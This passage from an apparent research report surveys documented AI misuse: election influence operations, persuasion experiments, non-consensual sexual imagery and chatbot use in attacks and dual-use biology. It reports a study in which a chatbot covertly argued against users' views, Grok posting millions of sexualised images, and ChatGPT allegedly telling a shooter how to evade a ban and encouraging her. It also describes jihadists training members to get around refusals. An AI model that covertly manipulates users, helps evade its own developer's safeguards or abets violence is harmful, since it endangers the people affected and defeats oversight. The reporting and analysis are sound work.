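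The Chinese campaign is the only one of the thirteen with a reported link to open-weight models. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan the campaign against Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also claimed that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. The evidence is firmer for CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. In 2025 the security firm Recorded Future reported that CopyCop ran its own uncensored copies of Meta's Llama 3.

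The Chinese operation continued with other models after the refusal, but it found little audience. By the user's count, one unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or about 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments. If the user's reports are true, the same teams had more success at silencing people, a harm that measures of persuasion don't capture. The reports describe critics who lost followers or stopped posting after harassment that included fake obituaries and thousands of false complaints to platforms.

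### Counting cases in 2024

The 2024 elections were the first big test of warnings about AI and democracy. One of the best-known fakes was a New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told people not to vote in the primary. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) concludes that such fakes had limited impact.

Two studies tried to count cases systematically. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined cases from around the world that *Wired* magazine had collected. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. They judged that people could have made content similar to the other half cheaply without AI, which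 implies that AI added little to what people could already do.

These counts cover only fakes that somebody noticed, so they could miss material in private messages, and they don't measure how anyone voted. The most serious dispute was in Romania, where in December 2024 the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election. The court's reasons included the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. But the intelligence documents the government published mostly described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, and it remains unclear how much AI contributed.

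### The US midterms of 2026

American campaigns spent far more on AI-generated ads in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found only about $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). By early October 2026, Franz and Ridout (2026) reported $80 million for the year in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Deck (2026) reported a final figure of $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, with 90% of the ads coming from groups affiliated with the Republicans.

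Unlike most covert operations, deepfake ads in the US midterm campaigns reached their audience through paid placement. One showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, singing in a dress. Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) put the cost of that ad campaign at six figures. Political ads in general have small effects, and while the spending shows that campaigns are no longer afraid to use AI, it doesn't show that an AI-generated attack ad works better than an ordinary one.

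Foreign governments were active too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 invented stories, credited to seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims. This gave voters another way to encounter the story, from a source more credible than an anonymous post.

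The number of voters who could come across such an answer depends on what counts as using AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), a review of the research, reports that only 8% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and that most political questions to chatbots are factual, such as when the vote takes place. But about 40% of voters in a political consultants' survey cited by Xinhua had received election details through an AI search summary. None of these figures shows whether anyone voted differently. The operations in Malaysia and Kenya show that people are preparing or selling such campaigns for other votes in 2026 and 2027, but not that the campaigns work.

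### How persuasive chatbots are in experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most demanding tests of AI persuasion so far. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to a charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

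The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and started within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An AI that posts one-line comments on social media, as many covert operations do, loses most of this advantage.

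The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Why one conversation beat eight weeks

Most such studies guarantee that the participant hears the argument. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that people must receive a message before they can accept it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both steps in conditions closer to everyday use.

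In one experiment, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants had a normal chatbot, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

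On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary) and the open effect was 0.36. The study's other estimates allow a rough breakdown of this tenfold difference.

- **Reach.** The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to create openings. Among people who did receive the intended argument, the effect was about 0.068, or double.
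- **Time.** Among those with an opening in the last 24 hours before the final survey, it was about 0.14, or double again. This step is the least certain because the participants' own behaviour determined who was in that group.
- **Strength.** The remaining gap, from 0.14 to 0.36, probably reflects a weaker message. The covert chatbot typically spent 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

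Even with better reach, the covert campaign would therefore have been far weaker than the open conversation. A company that pushed harder would risk exposure, and even this restrained campaign made users rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending. The experiment also gave the persuader a big advantage, because its chatbot was already part of people's routine, while a foreign propagandist usually starts with an account that nobody follows.

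### What could make the effects larger

The simplest way for AI to have more effect on elections would be for more people to discuss politics with it. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. If 1% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 21 points, the overall result would shift by about 0.2 points, which would matter only in a very close election. If 20% did, the shift would be about 4 points. The 4-point estimate is probably too high for a choice between well-known candidates, since a six-minute chat moved support for a presidential candidate by only nearly 4 points out of 100 in an American experiment described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Rival campaigns would also use the same tools, so some of their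 effects would cancel out.

Propagandists might also hold the conversations themselves. In one of the Iranian cases, people linked to an exiled opposition movement had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk politics with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. Because its material didn't spread widely, the operation was only in Category Two on the Breakout Scale. But a private conversation with someone you trust is much closer to the conditions in which AI persuades well, so the scale could easily underrate operations like this.

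Open-weight models can already change opinions in conversation. In a separate test of single conversations about basic income by Velez and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations, and the closed Claude Sonnet 5 moved it by 0.82. An operator running an open-weight model privately would have no account for an AI developer to close, but would still have to find people willing to talk to the model.

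## What happened with sexual images made without consent?

Unlike propaganda, a fake sexual image can do serious harm even if only a few classmates of the person it depicts see it. Open-weight models mattered earliest in this kind of misuse. Since late 2022, people have shared tens of thousands of files that make an open image model depict a particular real person, and offenders who make sexual images of children prefer open models because no company can watch what they do. But the largest known burst of sexualised images came from a closed model, xAI's Grok, which posted an estimated 1.8 to 3 million of them in under two weeks.

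### Base models, add-ons and nudify services

A base model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux can draw almost anything from a written description. It may have learned some famous faces, but it can't draw a private person who wasn't in its training data. Users get around this limit with add-ons, mostly LoRAs (low-rank adaptations), which are small files that change how a base model behaves without altering its original weights. Once someone has trained a LoRA on a modest set of photographs of a person, anyone with the same base model can use it to make any number of new pictures of that person. The files are easy to share and work offline.

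"Nudify" services require even less of the user, who uploads a photo of a clothed person to a website or app and gets back a fake nude made by a model on the operator's server. Operators rarely say which models they use, but many probably use open image models, so people who have never downloaded a model may still be using one. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months.

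In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned web images, included links to over 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. Stability AI had used parts of LAION-5B to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024, but nobody could withdraw the models already trained on it. Thiel's finding doesn't show that these images gave the models their ability to produce abuse material, because they were a tiny part of the data and models can combine things they learned separately.

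### Fifteen million downloads

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the best measure of the add-ons. It found 34,439 models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Nearly all were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. Users downloaded the models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

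The people depicted were overwhelmingly women. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two groups. Most of these models depicted actors, musicians or adult performers, but 13 depicted internet personalities, and one person elsewhere in the data had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers then labelled a separate set of Stable Diffusion and Flux variants by hand. They found 2,083 models of real people, 96% of them women, and no mention of consent.

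Uploads jumped in August 2024 with the release of Flux, which made better pictures and was cheap to adapt. By December, users were adding almost 2,400 celebrity models a month. A few enthusiasts uploaded a large share of the models, including one who uploaded 975, but half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, since tips for all these models came to roughly $1,500.

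Download counts don't measure how many sexual images people made. Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so creators had reason to hide what a model was for, and only 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy". For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't run any of the models, so they can't say how many people used them for pornography. Their count also omits anything people made privately or shared in closed groups. Hawkins, one of the three researchers, worked at Google DeepMind, which sells access to closed image models, but others can check the counts against public data.

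### Counting images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed, began tracking AI-made ones in 2023. For its first report on them, that October, the IWF examined a month of posts on one dark-web forum and found more than 2,500 illegal AI images realistic enough to treat as photographs under British law.

IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI images and videos for 2025. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 14%, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the latest count, for January to June 2026. The last two rows of the table come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the main American channel for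 reporting suspected online child exploitation.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-made still images assessed in Britain | – | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | 6,310 |
| AI-made videos assessed in Britain | – | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| CyberTipline reports with a link to generative AI | 4,700 | 67,000 | 1.5 million | – |
| The same, without Amazon's 1.1 million | – | – | about 400,000 | – |

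The IWF reports that AI videos increased by 26,385% in 2025, mainly because it had counted only 13 the year before. Video's rise from almost nothing to 43% of the material in one year is more informative. The IWF put 65% of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw. Still images fell by about a third over the same year, but then rose to 6,310 in six months, nearly three times the half-year average for 2025.

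These figures cover only what analysts found and assessed, and a single creator may post many pictures of the same child. The IWF can't see material that offenders keep on their own computers or send through encrypted channels. A rise could therefore come partly from better searching, although the change in video is so large that this is unlikely to explain it. The IWF says AI-made material is still a fairly small share of all the abuse images it handles.

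### Why the American figure jumped

NCMEC's total rose more than twentyfold in 2025, to 1.5 million reports, but most of the increase did not come from AI-made abuse images. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* attributes 1.1 million of the reports to Amazon's AI services and says they contained nothing that investigators could act on.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes Bloomberg's findings on the first 380,000 of Amazon's reports, from the first half of 2025. Amazon had compared material collected for training its AI models with a database of known abuse images. Every report concerned a picture of a real victim rather than an AI-made image. Finding such pictures before they reach a model is useful, but the reports provide almost no evidence about how people use AI.

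Of the other reports, more than 12,000 also concerned training data, and 133,000 had too little detail to classify. About 182,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, tried to generate it, or put existing abuse files into an AI tool. That alone is well above the 67,000 AI-related reports of every kind in 2024, so there was probably a real increase, but it was much smaller than the headline suggests. The increase may also reflect more AI companies looking for this behaviour and reporting it.

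Companies can report only what happens on their own services. Images made with an open-weight model on a home computer don't appear in these figures unless they turn up online later. The American numbers therefore mostly cover hosted tools, while the IWF's searches find finished images, whatever tool made them. Neither source shows what share came from open-weight models. Companies are also poor at recognising AI-made files. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, while the companies that submitted files labelled about 11,000.

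### Victims and schools

Surveys can include people whose images never reach a charity or the police. In a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, published in 2024, 2.2% said that someone had made or shared fake sexual images of them. Thorn, an American child-protection group, reported in 2025 that about one American teenager in 17 said this had happened to them. Many victims never find out, so the true rates could be higher, but respondents may also have counted crude edits that didn't involve AI.

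Survey figures are higher when the question is broader. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of a nude deepfake. Hundreds of pupils can hear about a single image, so the American figure is not an estimate of victims. The British figure may also include teenagers who only saw an image of somebody else.

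The IWF describes several school cases. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the images. In South Korea in 2024, Telegram networks circulated thousands of deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. Over 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Few of them would have had the skill or patience to make such pictures by hand, so the uplift from AI seems much clearer here than in fraud or propaganda.

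British children can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Not all of these images were AI-made. In the United States, NCMEC counted more than 275 directly identified victims of AI-made abuse material in 2024 and 2025. The offender often had direct access to the child, so some of these children may also have been at risk of other abuse.

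### Two weeks of Grok

Grok is a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Grok has an account on X, and in late December 2025 users began asking it to edit photos of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly, often where the person in the photo could see them. Interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

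Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period as sexualised. From this it estimated a total of about three million for the period, including images of men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of another sample of over 20,000 images.

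The estimates differ partly because the groups used different definitions. The Center's included anyone in underwear or swimwear, and none of the three percentages measures how many of the people were real and hadn't consented. The Center's often-repeated figure of 23,000 images of children is extrapolated from 101 images in its sample, and chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition. Even so, a mainstream product was sexualising pictures of children thousands of times a day.

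xAI ended most of it by changing the product. On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X stopped the account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothes. By then Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private, as Conger and colleagues found later that month. The public total therefore fell by more than the private harm did, and there is no count of the latter.

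### Open weights or careless hosting?

The Grok case shows that keeping a model's weights private protects people only if the developer uses its control over the model to prevent abuse. Grok also made the abuse far easier than a downloaded model does. Users needed no special equipment or technical knowledge, and the pictures appeared immediately on a huge social network. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos and edited photos aren't equivalent, but no earlier website is known to have published sexualised images of so many people so quickly.

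The total from open-weight models is unknown and may be much larger than the total from Grok. If each of the 15 million downloads on Civitai led to one sexual image, the total would be five times the highest estimate for Grok. Many of those downloads may have led to none, and others to hundreds.

The evidence against open weights is stronger for images of child abuse. The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders because they run privately and have no meaningful moderation. Developers cannot stop this use by closing accounts. IWF analysts have seen offenders warn each other not to use hosted services such as Grok, which might keep records, and some forums ban people who try. In December 2025, one dark-web forum offered 202 models, including some that reproduce the likeness of identified victims. Offenders have trained add-ons on images of a woman whom the IWF calls Olivia.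 She was abused between the ages of three and eight and is now in her twenties.

The offenders' preference has exceptions. In January 2026, the IWF said it had found sexual images of girls aged about 11 to 13 on a dark-web forum whose users claimed to have made them with Grok. A hosted service with weak safeguards may therefore attract even some of the people with the most reason to avoid hosted services.

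Websites that distribute open models also affect how much harm the models do. Hawkins and colleagues compared Civitai with Hugging Face, the largest general host of AI models. Among the Stable Diffusion variants they examined, 799 of 7,119 on Civitai depicted real people, compared with 11 of 3,872 on Hugging Face. The comparison isn't exact, because the sites attract different users and the researchers filtered the two sets differently. Civitai strictly enforced its rule against models designed for child abuse images. It blocked 400 attempts to upload them, and the researchers found no model on the site for making realistic pictures of children. A host could probably have kept out many models of adult women too, if it had wanted to.

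Careless hosting leads more ordinary people to try making these images, since most of them will use whatever is easiest. Open weights mean that committed offenders will always have a private tool, and that a victim can never be sure the images will stop. Stricter hosting can quickly reduce casual use, but it does little about private use.

### Laws, removals and bans

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal duty began in May 2026, too late to affect most of the figures above. It helps victims who know about an image and can find it, but it doesn't cover images that someone makes and keeps private. According to the IWF, no US federal law specifically banned models built to generate child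 abuse images as of March 2026.

Britain has gone further by making it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to generate child sexual abuse images, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The government also decided to let approved bodies such as the IWF test whether AI models can generate these images, which would otherwise risk prosecution. In September 2026, the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

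The European Union's ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of its effects. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones. The European Commission was still investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, which already requires large platforms to address such risks. Ofcom (2026) was also still reporting on its own Grok investigation in October, nine months after the images appeared. X had changed the product within about two weeks, probably because of public anger and the threat of penalties, since no regulator had yet imposed any.

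Bans by hosts have had some effect. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai banned models of real people. The news site 404 Media reported that by July users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. If Civitai removed roughly as many as the Oxford researchers had counted, about one in seven had reappeared. The rest became harder for casual users to find, although anyone who had already downloaded them still had them. Mr. Deepfakes also closed in 2025, after a company it relied on to operate stopped serving it.

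These measures have not visibly reduced the number of AI-made child abuse images, which was still rising in the first half of 2026. That is unsurprising, because most of the measures apply to public websites, and the offenders who make these images mainly work offline. Britain's ban on the models themselves targets these offenders more directly, but police can enforce it only if they find the model files.

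### Who saw it coming

This harm was easier to predict than most. In 2019, the security firm Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic. When OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it banned sexual content and at first stopped users from uploading photos of real faces. That September, weeks after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the US congresswoman Anna Eshoo asked the White House to act on the release, partly because people were already using the model to make pornography of real people.

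Some warnings about child abuse images were accurate in detail. In June 2023, researchers at Stanford and Thorn estimated that realistic AI-made images were still under 1% of the abuse material in the communities they studied. They expected the share to grow as open models improved. In its 2023 and 2024 reports, the IWF predicted that realistic video would follow still images. It found 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

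The best-known warnings about catastrophe from open-weight models paid less attention to this harm. Amodei's dated forecast and the study by Gopal and colleagues were about biological weapons. Seger and colleagues knew how easily users could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter, but fake nudes of a schoolgirl made by her classmates fall far below their threshold for extreme risk. The warnings were right that people would strip the safeguards from open models, and the first large group of victims were women and girls shown in fake photographs.

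Stability AI was too optimistic when it released Stable Diffusion under a licence forbidding harmful use and largely trusted users to follow it. Kapoor and colleagues, writing in 2024 with more than a year of evidence, were more realistic and expected the misuse to continue. Their advice to concentrate on hosting platforms looks sound after Civitai's ban. However, they were analysing open models, and the Grok images came from a company that could have blocked the requests from the first day.

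## Has AI been used in violent attacks or in work on weapons?

People have used chatbots while planning bombings and school shootings, and one research group links AI to more than 70 deaths in such attacks. No documented case comes close to 100 deaths, so there is no known mass-casualty misuse as of December 2026. Where details are public, the chatbot mostly gave attackers information they could have found with a search engine. The absence of mass-casualty misuse is least certain in Nigeria, where former members of Boko Haram say the group used AI routinely and where a single jihadist attack can kill more than 100 people. AI developers have also caught people using their models for research with possible biological weapons uses and for work on rockets and drones. Most of these users had links to states, and nobody is known to have died as a result.

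### Counting the cases

Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based group that helps online platforms deal with terrorist users, keeps the most widely cited list. In July 2026 it counted more than 30 public cases, at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths, according to figures reproduced by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body. The list includes cases where AI acted as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, which seems to exclude people who used it only for propaganda. The figures were unchanged in November, when Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026) repeated them.

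That Czech headline describes the 70 deaths as confirmed. People certainly died in these attacks, but it hasn't been established that AI caused any of the deaths. Under the tracker's definition, a case counts if AI assisted the attackers, even if they would have succeeded without it. As chatbots become as common as search engines, more attackers will have consulted one, even if it makes no difference to what they do. To detect a difference, researchers would need to compare these plots with similar ones that didn't involve AI, and a list of AI cases leaves those out.

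*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, gives a narrower count of at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. This list probably overlaps with the broader one, so their totals shouldn't be added together. In a further case, in late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack, and allege that the teenager may have used AI to plan it.

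### Two bombings in 2025

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the fireworks inside it exploded. Fortune (2025) reported that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was almost undamaged. The sheriff thought Livelsberger had probably planned something more destructive, but the truck's steel sides absorbed much of the force.

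According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, Livelsberger asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself. The sheriff called this use of AI a "game changer". In a statement reproduced by the website techyes, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal acts.

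That answer is probably right, although OpenAI has an interest in giving it. Most of Livelsberger's questions were about buying things, and a search engine would have answered them. He also had years of military training, so this was not a case of AI turning a novice into a bomber. The explosion was weak despite his training and the chatbot's help.

On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. It destroyed the building and threw debris across 250 yards. Bartkus died and four other people were injured, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an unnamed AI chat application that show Bartkus researching explosives in January, almost four months before the attack.

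Bartkus also had human help. Prosecutors accused Daniel Park, who shared his belief that people should not be born without their consent, of supplying about 270 pounds of a chemical used in homemade bombs. Park stayed with Bartkus for two weeks, and they ran "experiments" in the garage. Park died in custody that June, so this account was never tested at trial.

Bombers used the same chemical decades before chatbots existed, and they learned how from manuals and each other. Bartkus could probably have learned how with a search engine, although a chatbot may have saved him time. The material and the accomplice seem to have mattered more than the chatbot. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reviewed early cases and similarly found none in which AI gave attackers a capability that would have been hard to get by other means. That review covered only a few cases, and at least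 two of them may not have been terrorism.

### The school shooting in Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at a secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded. She had talked to ChatGPT about mass violence for more than a year.

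Much of what is known about those conversations comes from a complaint against OpenAI filed on 8 December 2026 by survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) describes the complaint, which quotes the chat logs. Lawyers trying to win the case selected the quotations, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

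Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations months before the attack and debated whether to tell the police. Its leaders decided not to and banned her account, so she opened another. According to the complaint, she told ChatGPT why she had lost the first account, and it told her how to avoid detection. It also allegedly advised her on firearms, helped her fix a 3D-printed magazine that she is believed to have used, and discussed the timing of school shootings with her on the day of the attack.

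A search engine or a gun forum could have answered most of the factual questions. But a search engine wouldn't have written a fake news story and an encyclopedia entry based on her wish to kill, or told her that she would be "worshipped" if she killed enough people. If the complaint is accurate, ChatGPT's most important contribution was probably encouragement. Gopal and colleagues worried that a patient AI tutor would make a biological attack seem feasible to people who would otherwise not try. Chatbots may also lead people to try attacks that need far less skill.

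It is hard to tell how much the AI's encouragement mattered, because Van Rootselaar also got encouragement from a human and might have gone ahead without either. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington State with conspiracy. They say she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the attack.

The case also shows that a closed model's developer has ways to intervene, but that they may achieve little. OpenAI could see the conversations, which the developer of a downloaded model can't, and it had eight months to warn somebody. It chose to ban the user, who got around the ban with little effort. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police, and the company says it has since become better at detecting people who return after a ban.

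### New Delhi and Florida

The deadliest attack with reported chatbot use appears to be the car explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi on 10 November 2025, which killed more than a dozen people. Tech Against Terrorism found that the al-Qaeda-aligned cell behind the attack had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making, according to *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026).

The suspects included several doctors, and Indian police had seized almost three tonnes of suspected bomb-making material from the network shortly before the explosion. People with that much education and material could have found instructions elsewhere, so ChatGPT probably contributed little. We would need to read the conversations to be sure, because a chatbot can still help an educated bomber by answering a question that a manual doesn't.

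In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety used the case to argue that chatbots are making mass shootings worse, according to KFBK News Radio's *AI Report* (2026). Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT aided violent acts. A shooter needs much less technical knowledge than a bomber, so the main question is whether a chatbot strengthens someone's intention or improves the plan. Chat logs record what the chatbot wrote, but we can't tell from them what the person would have done without it.

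### What former Boko Haram members described

All of these attackers were individuals or small cells. The best evidence about a large armed group comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings, published in July 2026. Members of both main factions said they had used AI to identify captured weapons, fix faults, improve explosives, plan attacks and work out afterwards what had gone wrong.

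Each faction had a specialist AI unit, which managed paid accounts on several platforms and answered questions that commanders passed to it. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, brought laptops to the camps and taught selected commanders how to write requests and get around refusals. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. When a service blocked an account, trained users moved to another.

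Interviewees thought that AI had made their bombs more powerful. One fighter said that after 60 of a force of 200 died in one attack, the group learned from AI to send small units into battle. Some of the advice was bad. The Decoder reports that one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that fighters could get over trenches. Eighteen died in training, and eight made the jump.

These are the recollections of 27 people, who may have exaggerated or misunderstood what AI contributed. Juelich did not measure the improvement and doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. Still, members of rival factions gave similar accounts of how their groups had organised the work. The training sessions some of them described took place between 2023 and 2025, so their accounts concern models weaker than today's.

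A search engine would have been a worse substitute for AI here than in Las Vegas, because fighters in a remote camp may not read technical English or know what a captured weapon is called. One former member, quoted by ADF Magazine, told Juelich that you could ask the question aloud and get a detailed answer. Users can also tell the AI what went wrong and try again, which is useful for repairs.

Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, and Juelich reports that Boko Haram had considered them in the past, but the group was using AI only for conventional fighting. This interest is a reason for concern about the group's aims, but it isn't evidence of what AI enables the group to do.

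### Five cases of biological research

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic published five cases of people using Claude for biology that could help a weapons programme. As far as the company knows, no private firm had published such cases before. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

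| User | Apparent purpose | How much Claude helped |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists with civilian and military ties, on a platform that hid where its customers were | A grant to study changes that make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Anthropic's filter blocked the application. Claude later helped edit research documents |
| A researcher at a credible institution | How bird flu adapts to mammals | Help with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks, mostly clerical and only from Anthropic's weakest models |
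| A customer of an unauthorised reseller, applying for a state-associated laboratory | A grant to study how poxviruses evade the immune system, with a focus on weakening them | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom toxins, aimed at painkillers and other drugs | Substantial help with the catalogue and with software for designing new variants |
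| A researcher in a national research programme | Redesigning toxins, largely described as medical work | Help with the computer design work and with progress reports |

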